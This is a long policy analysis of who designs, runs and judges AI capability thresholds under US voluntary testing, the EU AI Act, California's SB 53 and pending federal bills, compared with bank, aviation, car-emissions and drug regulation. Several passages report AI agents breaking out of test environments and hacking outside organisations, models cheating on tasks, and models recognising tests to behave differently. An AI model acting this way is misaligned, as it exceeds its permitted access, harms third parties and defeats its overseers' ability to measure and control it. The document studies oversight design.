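Testers also need a version of the model whose refusals don't hide what it can do. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, but the testers have to trust that such a version is otherwise the same as the one the developer plans to release. They could check by running both versions on ordinary tasks that neither refuses, such as fixing faulty code, and comparing the scores.

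Elicitation is harder without the developer's help. The developer's engineers have worked with the model for months and may know which tools and settings bring out its abilities, while a government team may have 30 days or less. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that Microsoft and government scientists will jointly develop datasets and procedures for testing the company's models. This should produce better tests, but it gives Microsoft some influence over how the government measures its models. The government can limit that influence by not sharing some of the test tasks with Microsoft.

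Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Gold that CAISI had fewer technical staff and less computing power than the large technology companies. CAISI's annual budget would pay for about 550 experiments as expensive as Anthropic's $18,000 test of AI agents on a safety problem, with nothing left for salaries. A developer can contribute computing power, but if it also decides how much to provide, it can limit how thoroughly the government can test its model.

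More money would not solve every problem with testing methods. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake it made while booking it. Governments need to read the full record of what an agent did, as METR did when it caught models cheating.

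Even the NSA, which specialises in codes, depends partly on what companies tell it about new abilities. On December 2, 2026, it issued a statement with CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director about AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies assessed the danger with those companies and concluded it was not "immediate and widespread".

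The NSA also warned that the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, were a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two statements are compatible because a threat can be serious without being immediate. The NSA may already have known about some of the weaknesses and had reasons not to disclose them, but it could not have learned from its own research which of them a company's unreleased model had found.

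Governments depend least on a developer when it publishes its model's weights. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test its models, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. Such models are becoming more important. The Straits Times reported in August that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was close to the best American models in some areas. The White House framework reportedly excludes open models, even though agencies could test them without the developer's permission.

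## Who sets the threshold under current law?

Participation is voluntary for developers under Executive Order 14409, but the EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind them. In the EU and California, lawmakers set a compute threshold that largely determines which developers have legal duties. Those developers then write their own capability thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether their models have crossed the thresholds.

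### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those "with systemic risk". Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission, the EU's executive arm, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That is 100 times the level at which the Commission considers a model that can generate language to be general-purpose, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

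The number is a way to identify the leading models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the class covers the most advanced models at the time and those with an equivalent impact, so its membership may change as the technology advances. By contrast, a capability threshold such as Anthropic's CB-1 depends on what a model could help somebody do. A model may stop being among the most advanced when a stronger one appears, yet remain just as useful to an attacker.

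Developers (the Act calls them "providers") count their own training compute. Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the notice can be due before the model is finished. If the Commission learns of an unreported model, it can designate the model without a notice from the developer.

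The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and reach in the European market. The Act presumes high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A model of moderate ability could therefore enter the class because many companies depend on it.

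#### Contesting the presumption

A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model doesn't belong in the class. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer must demonstrate, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

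The evidence will mostly be the developer's own evaluations, and the developer benefits if they show low ability. Placing the burden of proof on the developer provides some protection, because a weak or ambiguous test leaves the model in the class. The same test would leave the model out if the Commission had to prove high ability.

#### Changing the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. It does this through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers granted by the Act and which the European Parliament or the member governments can block. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, so it could raise the compute threshold to 10^26 or make a test score part of the criteria without a new law. The compute threshold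 was still 10^25 in the version of the Act in force on July 27, 2026.

### The Code of Practice and its risk tiers

The developer of a model in the systemic-risk class must assess and reduce its risks, but the Act doesn't state how much capability is too dangerous. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply. Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets developers rely on the Code until the EU publishes a formal standard. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

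The Code's safety and security chapter leaves it to the developer to set capability thresholds. For each systemic risk, the developer normally defines its own "systemic risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer must also justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It then tests the model and makes that decision. The Code generally expects independent outside evaluators to test the model too, with exceptions, such as when the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

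These rules ensure that every developer has a threshold it has not yet reached, but they allow developers to set different thresholds. Suppose one company's cyber tier begins when a model completes a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and another's begins at eight of ten. A model that succeeds in five of ten would be over the first company's threshold and under the second's, and both companies might be complying with the Code.

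Much also depends on how strictly the Commission reads "measurable". A strict reading might exclude a threshold like CB-2, for which Anthropic has given no figure, while a loose one would count the judgement of a panel of experts as a measurement. Developers draft the tiers, but the Commission can object to one that seems too lenient, because signatories send it their frameworks and a report on each model.

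### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can require access to the model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. In the United States, government testers still need the developer's agreement.

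According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. The Commission can fine companies for supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model, as well as for failing to manage risks. This makes enforcement easier, because it may be much simpler to prove that a developer withheld a test result than that its model was dangerous.

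#### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission's first prominent use of these powers concerns the AI agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, and Claude gained access to the systems of three organisations during cyber tests. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the tests, giving Claude real internet access instead of a simulation. Claude used fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

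In October, the European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their safety measures, outside evaluations and monitoring. According to KultureGeek, the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on November 24. It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

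The two sides may first have to settle whether the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

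If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover a model like Claude Mythos Preview while its developer was using it only internally. The official's reading covers more, but it makes coverage depend on an accident. If two companies ran the same test on equally capable models and only one company's model escaped, the Act would apply only to that company.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). For example, the law applies to a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations for its original training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

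A second test is revenue. A developer needs a safety framework only if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a capability threshold, however dangerous its model was. The Legislature acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that this may require another law.

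#### Enforceable promises

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify the thresholds, and no official has to approve them.

The Legislature did define catastrophic risk, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. This definition sets a minimum for h, the harm from each success, in the formula for expected harm, N × P ×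 h. The law gives no number for how likely the harm must be before the risk is "material", so the developer has to judge that and then work out which capabilities would make the harm that likely.

The state's Attorney General can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, makes misleading statements or fails to file required reports. SB 53 protects statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a reasonable misreading of the framework might excuse OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but a court would still have to decide what the framework required.

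Because the penalty depends on what the developer promised, a company with strict, precise thresholds has more ways to break the law than one with vague thresholds. Developers can also change their promises. If the change is material, SB 53 requires them to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. On its face, this would let a company loosen a threshold, release a model under it, and explain the change a few weeks later.

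#### What the state gets to see

SB 53 gives the state some information that a rule limited to released models wouldn't. A large developer's framework must cover risks from using its models inside the company. The developer must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a developer can include more in them than it would publish. But the developer writes them, and the office doesn't automatically receive the evidence behind them.

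When the developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies each redaction to the extent it safely can and keeps the unredacted text for five years. These rules apply to documents that developers publish under SB 53, so they would not necessarily cover an outside evaluator's report, such as METR's on Anthropic.

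#### Updating the definitions

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify this. Only the Legislature can change the definitions. The review doesn't cover the capability thresholds, which developers still set in their own frameworks.

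An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust definitions by regulation and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed both provisions to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. A law that needs a vote for each change will become outdated faster than one that an agency can update, as the Commission can in the EU. But a company that wants a higher threshold has to persuade a majority of legislators, in public, instead of a single agency.

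### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also relies on frameworks that developers write and publish. As Governor Kathy Hochul's office described the final agreement in December 2025, it differs from California's law mainly in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but rises to $3 million for later ones. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish yearly reports.

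Illinois followed with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Scott Singer and others, calls both states' frameworks similar to and inspired by SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus across American states and other countries that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks.

The table shows who performs the four tasks in the EU and California. New York divides them in much the same way as California.

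| Threshold | Designing the test | Running the test | Setting the threshold | Making the determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: systemic-risk class | EU lawmakers chose compute; the Commission can add benchmarks | The developer counts its compute | EU lawmakers; the Commission can amend the number | The developer notifies; the Commission rules on objections and can designate models itself |
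| EU Code of Practice: risk tiers | The developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer | The developer; the Commission can review it |
| SB 53: who has duties | The Legislature chose compute and revenue | The developer counts both | The Legislature | The developer at first; a court if the Attorney General sues |
| SB 53: capability thresholds | The developer | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | The developer | The developer; a court can check whether it followed its framework |

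### The case for "trust but verify"

SB 53's approach comes from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request. The reasoning, according to the Carnegie study, is that early rules may lock in ineffective policies because AI changes so quickly, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It relies on developers, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and it gives public bodies power to check their claims.

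Tests become saturated quickly, which supports part of this argument. If a legislature had written a test score into law in 2025, the score might have been useless by the time the law took effect. But this is a reason to keep test scores out of statutes, and an agency, not just a developer, could set and revise them. Developers' technical expertise also doesn't entitle them to choose how much risk the public should bear.

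Verification is still less developed than the other half of the approach. The study finds that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The state also has to decide which companies the policies should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports to prioritise.

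Some of these gaps come from SB 53's wording. The law requires a company's framework to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it doesn't require the company to let anyone test a model. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so if a model broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it on that ground.

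Several people who worked on the study have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53. According to the study, they did the work before they moved. The people who design the rules, apply them and have to follow them may be former colleagues, though that doesn't make the study's argument wrong.

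#### What California may change

A new California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations from January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. McNerney. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that another new law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

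Newsom's administration now wants to go much further. Its November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into testing procedures, carry out continuing assessments and give regulators unredacted findings. Developers could no longer rely on their own tests alone, and the state would have access to evidence unavailable to the public.

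The report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. At a state Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous had said that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise.

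Officials could order a developer to shut down a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime. None of this is binding. Legislators can propose bills when they return on December 7, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign them.

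### What three federal proposals would change

In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups asked US Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

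The FRONTIER Act would change the least about who sets thresholds. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations for testing. In the July version, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and license the verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers would still write their own capability thresholds, though a regulator could reject a framework that left out something essential. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. Without a federal standard, the secretary would have to judge case by case what counts as such a risk.

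The July version would also have barred states from adding certain duties. Representative Lori Trahan's revised outline, from November 19, would keep state laws that protect the public better. A week later, no bill text had followed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model and could no longer rely on its own finding that the model was safe enough. Like FRONTIER, the bill leaves the testing to independent verification organisations. The government's decision would therefore depend on how well those organisations elicit a model's abilities and on who chooses them.

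The SAFE AI Act would transfer the most authority from developers to the government. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the Act's sponsors, objects that currently "the companies write their own rules".

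Under this bill, public officials could eventually perform all four tasks. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If AI development continues at about twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a developer would make about as much progress in those 18 months as it previously made in three years. The bill also has only one Republican sponsor.

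#### Anthropic's own draft

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on a Politico report. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to stop the model.

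Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define the risks a developer must plan for, long before a disaster is near. Under the draft, the government could not block a model that threatened $900 million of damage and no injuries, or one that could cause a much larger disaster but not imminently.

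Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had, though he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic would accept outside testing and a government power to stop a model, but it supports a high threshold for using that power.

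Even when the government writes a threshold, its details can defeat the law's purpose. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

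## What happened when other regulators relied on companies' measurements?

Lawmakers who let AI developers test their own models are following a common practice. Regulators of banks, aircraft, cars and medicines have relied on companies' measurements for decades, mostly because the companies had the product, the data and the specialists. Each industry divides the four tasks differently.

| Industry | Designing the test | Running the test | Setting the standard | Making the determination |
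|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | The bank builds a risk model, which the supervisor approves | The bank | International committee and national lawmakers | A legal formula, using the bank's estimates |
| Aircraft (Boeing 737 MAX) | Boeing, under the regulator's rules | Mostly Boeing | The regulator | Boeing employees acting for the regulator on most items; the regulator for the final certificate |
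| Diesel cars | The regulator | The manufacturer, with some repeat tests by the regulator | The regulator | The regulator |
| Medicines | The company, often after agreeing the design with the regulator | The company | The regulator | The regulator |

### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are central banks and supervisors, agrees on minimum standards that national authorities turn into law. Under these rules, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and must have capital equal to a percentage of that total. If the percentage is 8%, a €100 million loan with a weight of 100% needs €8 million of capital. With a weight of 40%, it needs €3.2 million.

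Under the first Basel agreement, from 1988, all corporate loans had the same weight. This encouraged banks to make riskier loans, which paid more interest but needed no more capital. Basel II, introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the weights from their own estimates, above all the probability that a borrower would default within a year.

Supervisors required checks on these estimates. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. The supervisor then examined the model before approving it, and the bank had to check it every year against actual defaults.

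*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether this was enough. Of the 1,603 German banks in its data, 45 chose to use their own models. These banks switched one group of loans at a time, as the supervisor approved each model. While they waited, they also reported default estimates for loans that still had fixed weights, although these estimates did not affect the capital required.

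The researchers could therefore look at a firm that had borrowed from two of these banks, where only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank had to hold. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

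The banks' estimates were also lower than actual default rates. Behn and colleagues calculated that using the actual rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The same banks' estimates for loans with fixed weights were not too low in the same way, so bad luck in the financial crisis doesn't explain this well. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew the real risk.

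Banks underestimated defaults most on new loans, and didn't seem to lower their estimates for existing loans when the rules changed. In 2010, they underestimated the default rate on loans made in the year after the reform by about one percentage point more than on loans made in the year before. The study describes banks using the discretion that the rules gave them, without alleging fraud, and finds a larger gap between required capital and actual losses where banks had more discretion.

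*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found a similar pattern in the United States. It used syndicated loans, which several banks share, to compare different banks' risk estimates for the same loan on the same date. The data run from 2010 to 2013 and cover fifteen banks, some of which began reporting partway through. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Their estimates of the probability of default were up to one percentage point lower, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as 33%.

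The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that banks with little capital weren't just more optimistic. It was stronger for large loans and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Banks with little capital also made risk estimates that were less closely related to the interest they charged. This method can't show how far off the whole group was, because it compares banks with one another. If all fifteen had understated risk by the same amount, the comparison would have shown no difference.

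AI regulators could have several evaluators test the same model, as in the American study. They could also compare the effort a developer puts into tests that bring extra duties with its effort on similar tests that don't, as in the German study.

In the German study, however, banks' estimates were less biased for the few firms that had a public credit rating, perhaps because a supervisor could have compared the estimates with the ratings. Outside tests may therefore lead developers to measure more honestly, even if those tests are less thorough than the developers' own.

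### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision limited how much a bank could gain from using its own models. Its *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains that banks had an incentive to minimise risk weights, and that these weights varied more between banks than differences in their loans could explain.

The main limit is the output floor. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with a standard method that supervisors wrote. It must then use its own result or 72.5% of the standard result, whichever is higher. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's models give 40, the bank must use 72.5.

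The floor limits the damage from understatement without requiring a supervisor to prove that it happened. But it applies to the bank's total, not to each loan. Suppose the standard method gives 50 for a bank's mortgages and 50 for its business loans, while the bank's models give 45 and 30. The models' total is 75, so the floor has no effect, even though their figure for business loans is 40% below the standard one.

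The floor also treats honest and dishonest banks alike, so a bank whose loans really are very safe must hold more capital than their risk justifies. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, gives another reason to use internal models in *Finalisation of the Basel III reform agenda*, arguing that many risks would go unnoticed without them. A floor keeps some of this benefit, because banks still have a reason to build models.

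For some risks, the Committee went further and banned banks from using their own models to set capital. The ban covered shares and operational losses, such as fines for misconduct, which are hard to predict. The Committee also restricted banks' modelling of loans to other banks and large companies. These borrowers default so rarely that a bank has few past cases to check its estimates against.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Basel Committee reports further progress on Basel III implementation* (2025) states that the output floor was in effect in about 80% of the Committee's member jurisdictions by October 2025. The United States plans to rely on models even less. Orrick (2026) reports that American regulators proposed in March to replace the largest banks' two calculations with a single one based on standard methods. According to Mondaq, the proposal would end the use of internal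 models for credit and operational risk but still allow them for market risk, without an output floor.

Standard methods don't necessarily make regulation stricter. The American plan would lower banks' capital requirements by about 5%, according to 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). The authority that writes the standard method decides how demanding it is, and banks lobby over that too.

The Committee's reasoning about rare defaults applies even more strongly to AI catastrophes, because developers have no past cases to check their estimates against. The Committee's remedy, the floor, is harder to copy. It works because supervisors already had a standard method for calculating the 100, and AI regulators have no agreed equivalent.

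### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies every new aircraft design but doesn't have enough staff to check every part itself. For more than 50 years, it has let qualified people in the industry do some of this work on its behalf. Flying became much safer over that period, so delegation doesn't always fail.

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, some Boeing employees decided on the FAA's behalf whether many parts of the aircraft met the agency's rules. The FAA was supposed to delegate routine, low-risk items and stay directly involved in new or safety-critical ones.

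Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes a faulty reading set it off repeatedly.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the FAA had delegated a growing share of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing. Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft.

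Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA never saw this test result, and no rule required Boeing to share it. In 2016, one of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, but only inside the company. In a Boeing survey that November, 39% of employees in this role said they had experienced undue pressure.

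The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The FAA had kept the power to refuse a certificate, but it did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, so it lacked the knowledge to use that power well.

Keeping the decision inside government would not have been enough either. The House investigation found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 43% of respondents in the FAA's safety division thought the agency delegated too much.

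#### Judging a new design by what had changed

The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA therefore focused on what had changed since earlier versions, and the MAX didn't have to meet many of the newer safety rules. An international group of aviation authorities warned that small changes can affect the whole aircraft, including how the crew handles it.

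Investigators disagree about how much this mattered. Experts told a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary that treating the MAX as a completely new design would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called that conclusion "utterly incorrect".

AI developers take a similar risk when they judge a new model mainly by comparing it with an older one. Suppose the older model could complete every step of an attack except one. If the new model can do the missing step, it would be far more dangerous, even though the comparison would show only a small overall improvement.

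#### What the 2020 reform changed

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including the workings and possible failures of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates decisions on new safety-critical features. It also individually approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and their supervisors can be fined for interfering with them.

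The law left delegation in place because the FAA still needs the industry's engineers. An expert panel that the law created reported in 2024 that Boeing had made interference with these employees less likely, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings. As of June 2026, two of the watchdog's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open, including one that the FAA update its rule on modified designs.

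Companies can influence even the tests that a regulator runs. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions, which the agency ran before letting the 737 MAX fly again.

AI developers have more freedom under California's SB 53 than Boeing had under the FAA. The FAA wrote the safety rules and issued the final certificate, whereas AI developers write their own capability thresholds and need no certificate. The FAA could also ground the 737 MAX after the crashes. A regulator could similarly order a developer to switch off a model on the company's servers, but it could not recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

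### The car that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to pass an emissions test that the regulator designed. In this test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. In the United States, manufacturers run most of these tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of them. The EPA also sets the limits and issues the certificates, so Volkswagen could not choose the test or the threshold.

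Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by programming its cars to behave differently during them. The engine software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test, the car runs on rollers, so the wheels turn but nobody steers, and the speed follows a published schedule. When the readings matched a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

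The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions while trying to show that diesel cars could be clean on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads in California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard laboratory test.

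The university published its results in May 2014, but 16 months passed before the public learned the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company could explain the results. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software it used to cheat.

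The regulators could force Volkswagen to explain without first finding the relevant code, because the company needed their approval for its next models. The European Union later added a road test to its approval process, which is much harder for software to recognise because traffic, weather and routes vary.

Some AI models also recognise tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, so investigators could look for instructions, emails and the people responsible. But a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it. A rule that punishes deliberate deception would not prevent that, and the developer might be as badly misled as the regulator.

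Checking a model in real use is also harder than checking a car. The engineers in West Virginia needed only a few ordinary cars and some portable equipment, but an outside evaluator can't rent an unreleased model. Watching ordinary use would also reveal very little about whether a model can help with a biological attack, because years may pass without anyone asking it to, whereas a car pollutes every time somebody drives it.

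### Drug trials that companies run

A company has to show the regulator that a new drug is safe and works before selling it. The company, called the sponsor, pays for the trials and usually designs and manages them, often through contractors. Drug regulation therefore leaves as much of the testing to companies as AI regulation does, but it places much tighter limits on how they do it.

In the United States, the sponsor usually discusses the design of its main trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance, and can get the agency's written agreement. The trial plan names the primary endpoint, which is the main result used to judge the drug, such as the number of deaths within two years. It also states how many patients the trial needs and how the sponsor will analyse the results. Doctors assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, and where possible neither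 doctors nor patients know who received which.

US law requires the sponsor to register most such trials in a public database within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to later report the results there. The FDA inspects trial sites and compares their records with what the sponsor submitted. It also receives data on individual patients, so its statisticians can repeat the analysis or try a different one.

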